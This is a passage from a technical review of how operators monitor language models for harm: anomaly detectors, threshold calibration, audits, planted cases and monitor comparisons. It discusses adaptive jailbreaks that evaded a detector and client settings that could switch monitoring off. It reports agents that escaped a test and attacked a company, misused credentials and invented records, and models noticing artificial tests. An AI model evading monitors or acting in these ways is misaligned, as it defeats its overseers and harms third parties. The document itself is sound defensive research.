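Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters, the size of the mask and the settings of the competing methods by AUROC, which is a form of hidden supervision. These choices made a large difference. On Ministral, the cluster-distance detector scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, it scored 0.915 when it kept 200 features and 0.378 when it kept 50. On Gemma, it did better with 50 features (0.820) than with 200 (0.549). An operator without labels could easily pick a setting that performs worse than guessing.

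The choice of layer also mattered, though they did not tune it. In a later check on Llama 3 8B, using only the jailbreaks, the AUROC was 0.956 at the chosen layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24. Layer 24 was tested with the other settings used for layer 25, which probably explains part of the drop.

The trusted set also contained the safe parts of the test benchmarks, which included the model's own refusals of the jailbreaks. The safe test cases therefore closely resembled the examples the detectors had learned from, so these results are best read as an upper estimate of how well the detectors would perform in use.

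### Recovery with 1% of the labels

Adding unfamiliar harmless text (sentence completions and ordinary requests for help) lowered the cluster-distance detector's AUROC to between 0.27 and 0.75. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of this new text.

Chen and colleagues then corrected the scores using labels for 1% of the harmful cases and 1% of the new harmless ones, about 3,100 and 540 examples. The detector itself stayed the same. For each cluster $c$, a program fitted two numbers to turn the old score $s(x)$ into a new one:

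$$g(x) = a_c \, s(x) + b_c$$

Each cluster needs its own pair of numbers because a single pair for all clusters would leave the ranking of cases unchanged. Separate pairs work because the two kinds of unfamiliar text end up in different clusters. On every model, two to nine clusters held half of the harmful cases, and one to three others held half of the new harmless text. Suppose a harmful case scores 8 in one cluster and a harmless sentence completion scores 12 in another. If the program adds 3 in the first cluster and subtracts 6 in the second, the scores become 11 and 6, so the harmful case correctly ranks higher.

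The program can also make $a_c$ negative, which reverses the ranking within a cluster. Every model had some clusters where harmful cases were closer to the centre than safe ones. If a cluster has few labelled examples, its two numbers stay close to the pair fitted to all clusters together.

| Model | AUROC after correction | New harmless text flagged, before | New harmless text flagged, after | Harm detected after correction | Harm detected by labelled probe |
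|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.973 | 73% | 1.2% | 84% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.978 | 16% | 1.5% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.985 | 83% | 0.3% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.969 | 12% | 4.1% | 78% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.962 | 62% | 2.6% | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.986 | 92% | 0.2% | 97% | 91% |

AUROC recovered to at least 0.96 on every model, but detection rates varied more. On Gemma, the corrected detector had a slightly higher AUROC than the labelled probe (0.962 against 0.953) but detected only 68% of harm, compared with the probe's 80%. The reconstruction detector did better after the same correction, detecting 84% to 98%. The paper also reports that the uncorrected cluster-distance detector caught between 0% and 30% of harm in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% to 68% it caught in the main test at nominally the same threshold.

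Even about ten labelled harmful cases raised the AUROC of the cluster-distance detector to between 0.73 and 0.89. However, Chen and colleagues warn that such a rough correction can make the detector worse when the safe traffic is familiar and the detector already works well.

Even at 1%, the 3,100 harmful examples are more than three times the 900 that *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* used to train, validate and test a labelled probe. An operator with that many labels could train an ordinary classifier. The labelled examples also came from the same collections as the test cases, so the result shows that labels can correct for a kind of unfamiliar text once examples of it have been labelled, but not whether they help with kinds that appear later.

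The correction may also reduce the detector's ability to find new harms, because it partly learns which clusters tend to contain harm. If a new kind of harm falls into a cluster that the labels have marked as harmless, it will score lower than it would have without the correction.

### A theorem about safe cases

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for the cluster-distance detector. It compares the fitted detector $\hat f$ with an ideal one, $f^\star$, which follows the same recipe but knows the exact distribution of safe cases. Both use the same threshold. Under several assumptions about the clusters and scores, and with enough trusted examples, the following holds with high probability:

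$$P_0\big(\hat f(Z) \neq f^\star(Z)\big) \le \eta + L\,\varepsilon_n$$

The left-hand side is the share of safe cases on which the two detectors disagree. On the right, $\eta$ is the share of safe cases that the fitted detector assigns to a different cluster from the ideal one, $\varepsilon_n$ is the error in the cluster centres, and $L$ measures how many safe cases score close to the threshold. Part of $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks in proportion to

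$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{n\,\pi}}$$

where $n$ is the number of trusted examples, $\pi$ is the smallest cluster's share of them, and $s$ is the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster. Four times as many examples halve this part of the error. Since $s$ is far smaller than 16,384, the bound helps explain why the method can work at all with so many features. The other errors come from the clustering, and the theorem does not show that they shrink.

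The theorem doesn't bound the miss rate. If the ideal one-class detector misses 54% of harmful cases, a detector that agrees with it on every input does too. Chen and colleagues state that local sparsity alone cannot show whether the safe data contain the information needed to recognise harm.

### A few labels in other kinds of data

Older research also suggests that a few labels can help a great deal. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 anomaly detection methods on 57 datasets, mostly tables of medical, financial and similar records. Fourteen methods used no labels, seven used a few, and nine were ordinary classifiers. None of the label-free methods was statistically better than the others. When 1% of the anomalies in the training data were labeled, most of the methods designed for a few labels beat the best label-free method.

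But a correct assumption about the anomalies sometimes helped more than labels. Han and colleagues also created artificial anomalies of four known types, such as points far from all the normal data, or records whose individual values are normal but whose combination is not. The best label-free method for a given type beat even the methods with full labels. An operator who knew what harm looks like in a model's activations could benefit in the same way, but no description of it exists. In the tests with 1% of labels, the labelled anomalies also came from the same mixture as the other anomalies, an advantage that an operator facing new attacks would not have.

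Deep SAD, which *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) introduced, adds a few labels to Deep SVDD. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), which applies the method to radar data, gives the objective as

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big(\lVert \phi(\tilde{x}_j; W) - c \rVert^2\Big)^{\tilde{y}_j} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

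The first sum moves the $n$ unlabelled examples, which the method treats as normal, towards the centre $c$. The second covers the $m$ labelled examples, weighted by $\eta$. For an anomaly, $\tilde{y}_j$ is −1, which turns the squared distance into its reciprocal. An anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10 to the second sum, while one at a squared distance of 4 adds only 0.25. This pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre and penalises the network for sending every input to the same point.

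*Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested Deep SAD on small pictures of clothing. The labelled anomalies came from two randomly chosen classes, but the test also included other anomalous classes.

| Labelled anomalies, share of training set | AUROC, one normal class | AUROC, three normal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.877 | 0.783 |
| 1% | 0.881 | 0.835 |
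| 10% | 0.904 | 0.845 |

Labeling the first 1% of the training data helped much more when the normal data were varied, which is encouraging for chat traffic because it is also varied. However, results differed by about 0.05 between runs, so the pattern is uncertain. Chen and colleagues did not test Deep SAD on activations.

### When the labelled cases are unrepresentative

A few labels can also make a detector worse at finding harms they don't cover. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions that also learned from labelled anomalies, using pictures of clothing, satellite measurements and records of radio-spectrum misuse. The versions trained with labels did better on some kinds of anomaly and worse on others.

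Ye and colleagues measure the effect of the labels as the difference in detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. In an invented example, a detector trained on safe data catches 60% of both drug and fraud requests. After training on labelled drug requests, it catches 90% of drug requests but only 45% of fraud requests, a gain of 30 points for drugs and a loss of 15 for fraud. An operator who tested only on drug requests would miss the loss. They point out that estimating the overall effect requires a representative sample of anomalies, which the operator lacks.

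*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) tested classifiers on coloured digits, where red digits and the digit one counted as normal and everything else was an anomaly. A classifier trained with unrelated images as stand-in anomalies reached an AUROC of 0.98. When the training anomalies were real but all blue, the AUROC fell to 0.75. The classifier had apparently learned to detect blue, so it did poorly on anomalies of other colours, such as a cyan five or a yellow eight.

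An operator's labels are likely to be biased in this way. If reviewers label only the cases that the current monitor flags, they will label only the kinds of harm it already detects.

### Finding harmless cases to label

Anomaly detectors raise many false alarms, but these can be useful as training data. In August 2025, the security company Sophos described a system that uses them this way to recognise malicious commands typed into computers. Its classifier had too few examples of harmless commands that were rare or complicated.

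In the larger of two versions, Sophos ran three anomaly detectors on about 50 million different commands a day. A program removed near-duplicates from the results, and o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each remaining command as harmless or malicious. Analysts checked a week of these labels and found nearly all the "harmless" ones correct. Sophos then added the commands labelled harmless to the training data of an ordinary classifier trained on labelled data.

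| Training data | AUROC on commands from real incidents | AUROC on the following three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labels from several sources | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| The same, plus harmless anomalies | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| Labels from simple text rules | 0.707 | 0.999 |
| The same, plus harmless anomalies | 0.769 | 0.999 |

No one could have told from the last column that the first classifier was poor at detecting real incidents. The improvement was less reliable with a smaller sample of commands, which raised the first classifier's AUROC to 0.806 but made almost no difference to the classifier based on text rules. These are the company's own measurements.

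A safety monitor could use the same approach. An anomaly detector would find text like the sentence completions that misled Chen and colleagues' detector, and a teacher model could easily mark it as harmless. The labelled monitor would then raise fewer false alarms on unusual but innocent requests. Because this approach still relies on the labelled monitor to identify harm, it would not by itself reveal a new kind of attack.

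### Labelled monitors on unfamiliar harms

The case for label-free detectors depends largely on how badly monitors trained with labels fail on harms missing from their training data, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Hawkins and colleagues removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on that type. It detected 96% of role-play jailbreaks and between 96% and 100% of each of three types that claim special privileges for the model. The lowest detection rate was 92%, for jailbreaks that give an ethical reason to break the rules. A classifier trained on all the types detected 98%.

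These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would handle a truly new attack. Removing one of the three privilege types left two similar types in the training data. Many of the jailbreaks had also been sorted into types by other classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some examples of a removed type may have stayed in the training set.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested a labelled monitor that uses activations. At each of several layers, the monitor finds the labelled examples most similar to a new input and computes the share that are malicious, then averages these shares over the layers. The test attacks included text and images, and most came from collections not used for training. With Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.87, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on text. This was a good result on unfamiliar data, but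 the false-alarm rate was above the 0.1% limit that the researchers had used to choose the threshold on their validation data.

They also tested the monitor on a Gemma 4 model that had not been used to choose its settings. They supplied labelled examples processed by the new model and kept the other settings. With the old threshold, the F1 score was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Setting a new threshold with labelled validation data raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.98. In this case, a monitor trained with labels kept much of its ability to rank inputs but needed fresh labels to set the threshold.

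Martin and Roger's results on cyber harm also suggest that labels for one harm can help detect another. But Wang and colleagues' probes, which were trained with labels, missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets. The training data may explain the difference. Hawkins and colleagues and Azov and colleagues trained on a mixture of attacks, while a probe trained on one narrow collection can rely on that collection's style.

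Label-free detectors can fail on unfamiliar attacks too. Chen and colleagues tested their cluster-distance detector on two models, using jailbreaks that a program adjusted until the model stopped refusing. The attacks succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. They attribute this to a general weakness of fixed defences against adaptive attackers, and claim only that their method detects new, non-adaptive harms. But the attack adapted to the model's refusals and never used the detector's anomaly score, so the detector failed on unfamiliar jailbreaks that had not been adapted to evade it.

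None of these studies compares labelled and label-free monitors on a harm that is new to both. Such a comparison would show whether label-free detectors, which are less accurate on known harms, are better at detecting new ones. Chen and colleagues do not recommend unsupervised detectors as standalone replacements for labelled monitors.

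## How can the alarm threshold be set and missed cases counted?

An operator can set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate even for a monitor trained without harmful examples, because that rate depends only on safe cases. Counting missed harmful cases is much harder because they are unlabeled among the sessions that raised no alarm, and they may be very rare.

### Ranking a new case among trusted ones

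Bates, Candès and colleagues describe a way to calibrate any anomaly score in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). The operator keeps $n$ trusted cases out of training and scores them with the finished detector. A new case $x$ with anomaly score $a(x)$ then gets the conformal p-value

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a(x_i) \ge a(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the count covers the trusted cases that score at least as high. The monitor raises an alarm when $u(x)$ is at or below the target false-alarm rate.

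With 999 trusted cases and a target of 5%, the alarm sounds when $u(x)$ is at most 50/1,000, which means that no more than 49 trusted cases score at least as high as the new one. If the new case is safe and comes from the same source as the trusted ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (assuming no ties). It therefore has exactly a 5% chance of landing in the top 50 and setting off the alarm.

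The argument holds for any distribution of scores, however good or bad the detector is. A detector that scored cases at random would still have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its detection rate would also be only 5%.

With $n$ trusted cases, the p-value can never be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a strict target needs a large trusted set. A 5% target needs at least 19 cases. A target of 0.05%, the share of queries that Anthropic's finished system flagged, needs at least 1,999.

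The 5% is an average over all the trusted sets an operator might have collected, and Bates and colleagues point out that a company with one set may find this too weak. With 999 cases, the true false-alarm rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of possible sets. They construct stricter p-values that hold at every threshold at once, for all but a small share of sets. An operator who needs only one threshold can make a modest change. Raising the alarm when at most 38 trusted cases score as high as the new case, instead of 49, gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The smallest usable set then grows from 19 cases to 59 for a 5% target, and from 1,999 to 5,990 for a 0.05% target. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that such minimum sample sizes are older than language-model monitoring.

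By the same arithmetic, random variation is an unlikely explanation for Min and colleagues' extra false alarms, at least on their worst model. With 200 clean examples and a target of 10%, only about one calibration set in a hundred would produce a true false-alarm rate as high as 15.7%.

Pooling p-values can cause too many false alarms. An operator might pool the p-values of a day's sessions to test whether the day contained anything unusual. These p-values all depend on the same trusted set, so a set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard pooling method, gives a false alarm on 20.5% of harmless batches instead of 5% when the trusted set is large and the batch is three times its size.

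### When use changes

The guarantee requires new safe cases to resemble the trusted set. When they don't, false alarms can multiply, as they did on the harmless text that Chen and colleagues added to their tests. The false-alarm rate can also fall when use changes, for example if users start asking more routine questions. Nobody is likely to complain, but the threshold is then higher than it needs to be and may miss more harmful cases.

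*ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to molecule design and similar tasks, mentions extensions for a changed mix of inputs. The basic idea is to weight the trusted cases to match the new mix. If 80% of them are about cooking and 20% about programming, and safe traffic is now split evenly, each cooking case counts as 0.625 of a case and each programming case as 2.5. Weighting can't help with a new subject that the trusted set doesn't cover, so the operator would need fresh trusted cases on that subject.

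Even if nothing changes, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over users. If 95% of safe requests are in English and set off alarms 3% of the time, while safe requests in other languages set them off 43% of the time, the overall rate is still 5%.

High-scoring harmful cases in the trusted set raise the alarm threshold. The false-alarm limit still holds, but the monitor misses more harmful cases. For example, if ten of the 999 trusted cases are harmful and have the highest scores, only about 4% of safe cases raise an alarm.

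### Rare harm among many alarms

Suppose a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90% checks one million sessions, 100 of them harmful. It flags 90 harmful sessions and 49,995 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 557 is correct. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 8,000 hours.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
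|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The lower rows are optimistic because they keep the detection rate at 90%, although raising the threshold would normally reduce it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites PrefixGuard, an AI agent monitor tested on four benchmarks, as an example of a system that ranks well but does not produce useful alarms at low false-alarm rates.

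Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ cases, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the tolerated share, and flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. They prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms is at most $q$. But to raise 100 alarms among a million sessions with $q$ set to 10%, the procedure needs 100 p-values of 0.00001 or lower. P-values that low require at least 99,999 trusted cases, and with exactly that many, a session must score above all of them to be flagged. None of the label-free detectors discussed so far comes close to separating harmful sessions from harmless ones that well.

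A review from October 2026 shows how the problem looks in practice. The data company Snowflake ran a detector for cyber misuse on records of its own staff's work with AI agents, and reviewed 610 flagged sessions:

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the alarms were confirmed, or 8% if every unresolved case is real. Most of the rest came from legitimate work that resembled an attack step by step, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Reviewers had to look up who had asked for the action and whether that person was allowed to request it, because the actions alone did not show this. A lower false-alarm rate on ordinary office work would not have helped much with these cases.

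The detector selected the sessions, so Snowflake does not present the figures as the detector's accuracy in production. For the same reason, the figures can't be used to count misses. Calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of harmless sessions that passed without an alarm, which the figures don't include.

### Calibrating with labelled answers

Risk control methods set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies them to monitors that check an answer while the model is still writing it. After every step, another model, the verifier, estimates how likely the answer is to be safe, and the alarm sounds the first time this estimate drops below a threshold $\lambda$.

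Repeated checks multiply the opportunities for error, as with the 50 descriptions per transcript in Anthropic's audit. Schirmer and colleagues therefore count a false alarm once per answer, however many steps trigger it. With $\hat R(\lambda)$ for the share of $n$ safe calibration answers that raise an alarm, and $\epsilon$ for the limit, their simpler rule picks the highest $\lambda$ that satisfies

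$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

With 999 safe answers and a false-alarm limit of 5%, at most 49 answers may raise an alarm, as with the conformal p-value. A second, more cautious rule uses an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate, so that the limit holds for most calibration sets and not just on average.

Labels are used to limit false alarms only by identifying safe answers, which a trusted set could also supply. They are more useful for limiting misses, which requires harmful examples. With 99 labelled harmful answers and a limit of 10%, the same reasoning allows nine misses. With fewer than nine such answers, only a threshold that flags everything meets the limit. The operator also has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results from the threshold chosen to limit misses.

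Schirmer and colleagues compared their rules with e-valuator, a sequential test that learns how scores are distributed at each step and accumulates evidence as the answer grows. Such tests use a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 on safe answers, which means it reaches 20 at any point in no more than 5% of them. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate results at a false-alarm limit of 20%. "Position" is how far through the text the alarm came, on average.

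| Task | Detected, threshold | Detected, sequential test | Position, threshold | Position, sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths by Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Wrong maths by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful answers (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did about as well on three of the four tasks and never raised its alarm later. On the red-teaming conversations, it raised alarms earlier but missed far more harm. The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. The FineHarm verifier had been trained on labelled examples from the same collection, while the red-teaming test used the general-purpose Llama Guard.

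Schirmer and colleagues also tested a label-free score on Mistral's maths. They replaced the verifier's score with the lowest probability the model gave to any of its own words in a step, which needs no labels and no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the detection rate dropped from over 90% to around 50%. Calibration still controlled false alarms, but it could not make up for the weaker signal.

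A false alarm limit of 20% or 30% would be useless for rare harms, since it could allow 200,000 or more false alarms per million sessions. The guarantees also assume that future answers resemble the calibration set, and the same condition applies to a trusted set.

### Auditing sessions without an alarm

In a random audit, a reviewer checks some unflagged sessions, chosen regardless of their scores. This can reveal any kind of missed case that the reviewer is able to recognise.

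OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring its own agents in which activation probes flag activity for a language model to review. The reviewer's verdicts are teacher labels. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misbehaviour. Activity from two important sources, OpenAI's most advanced training runs and internal use of its coding tool Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit.

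In the example of a million sessions, about 950,000 raise no alarm, and a 5% audit of those covers close to 50,000. If the audit finds no harm in 50,000 sessions, the rule of three for labelled cases gives an upper limit of 3/50,000, or about 60 missed sessions per million. The monitor caught 90 harmful sessions, so it could have missed as many as 40% of all harmful sessions.

The true number of misses in the example is ten. A 5% audit would include none of them about 60% of the time, so an operator could easily conclude that the monitor misses nothing. Lowering the limit to ten misses per million sessions would require auditing 300,000 sessions and finding no misses.

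Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of harmful sessions, the limit rises from 60 per million to 75. If the reviewer also wrongly marks one harmless session in a thousand, the audit produces about 50 false finds that people must check. An audit can concentrate on sessions that scored just below the threshold, as long as it records each session's chance of selection and weights the results to match. For example, a harmful session found where the audit checks one in twenty counts as twenty. Concentrating the audit this way makes the estimate more precise if missed harmful sessions tend to have fairly high scores, and less precise if they score like harmless ones.

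Sampling rates vary widely. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews 0.2% of sessions, or one in 500, in one part of its internal traffic. The incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests occurred in that part.

An audit also covers only the traffic that reaches it. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI risk, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that the system should have checked may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that two settings under the client's control switched monitoring off. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws. A gap that the client can control is worse than random loss, because an agent trying to avoid the monitor could use those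 settings to switch it off.

### Planting known cases

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure an earlier monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get harm past the safeguards. Similarly, an operator can plant a test case by inserting a session known to be harmful into the traffic, then check whether an alarm reaches the people who should receive it.

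If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted cases, its miss rate on cases of that kind is between about 2% and 11%, with 95% confidence. Planted cases can also reveal how many harmful sessions the auditor recognises and whether some traffic never reaches the monitor.

The result doesn't carry over to harms that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a partial remedy. Auditor agents use a large amount of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave, adapting each attempt to the last, and the company then checks whether the safeguards would detect what they find. The agents found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The search adds test cases that a person wouldn't write, but only for failures that the agents manage to provoke.

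Artificial cases may also be easier to catch than real ones. OpenAI warns that models are getting better at noticing when a situation is artificial, and may then behave differently. With a one-class detector, a planted session may also stand out simply because a program wrote it. A sensible control is to plant harmless sessions produced in the same way. If they set off as many alarms as the harmful ones, the detector is responding to how the sessions were made.

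Recorded incidents avoid the artificial wording, but results on them may not carry over to new incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour to its improved monitors. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result, and OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so success on it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for the original tests, so the original failure had little to do with thresholds.

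### Comparing two monitors

Two monitors can be used to estimate how many harmful sessions both miss, if their errors are independent. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 harmful sessions among the first monitor's alarms and 50 among the second's, including 30 that both caught. The second monitor caught half of the first monitor's 60. If it catches half of all harmful sessions, its 50 detections imply a total of 100. Together the monitors found 80, so they probably missed 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

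The estimate is too low when both monitors miss the same kinds of harmful sessions. Another 100 harmful sessions that neither monitor flags would change none of the three counts, so the operator would still estimate 20 misses when the true number was 120. Such shared misses are likely in practice, even between detectors that don't read the same activations. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

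Disagreements between the monitors are more informative. In the example, reviewers confirmed harm in 30 sessions that only the first monitor flagged and 20 that only the second flagged. The other monitor missed each of these sessions, so the operator can use them as labelled examples from real traffic to learn what kind of harm that monitor overlooks.
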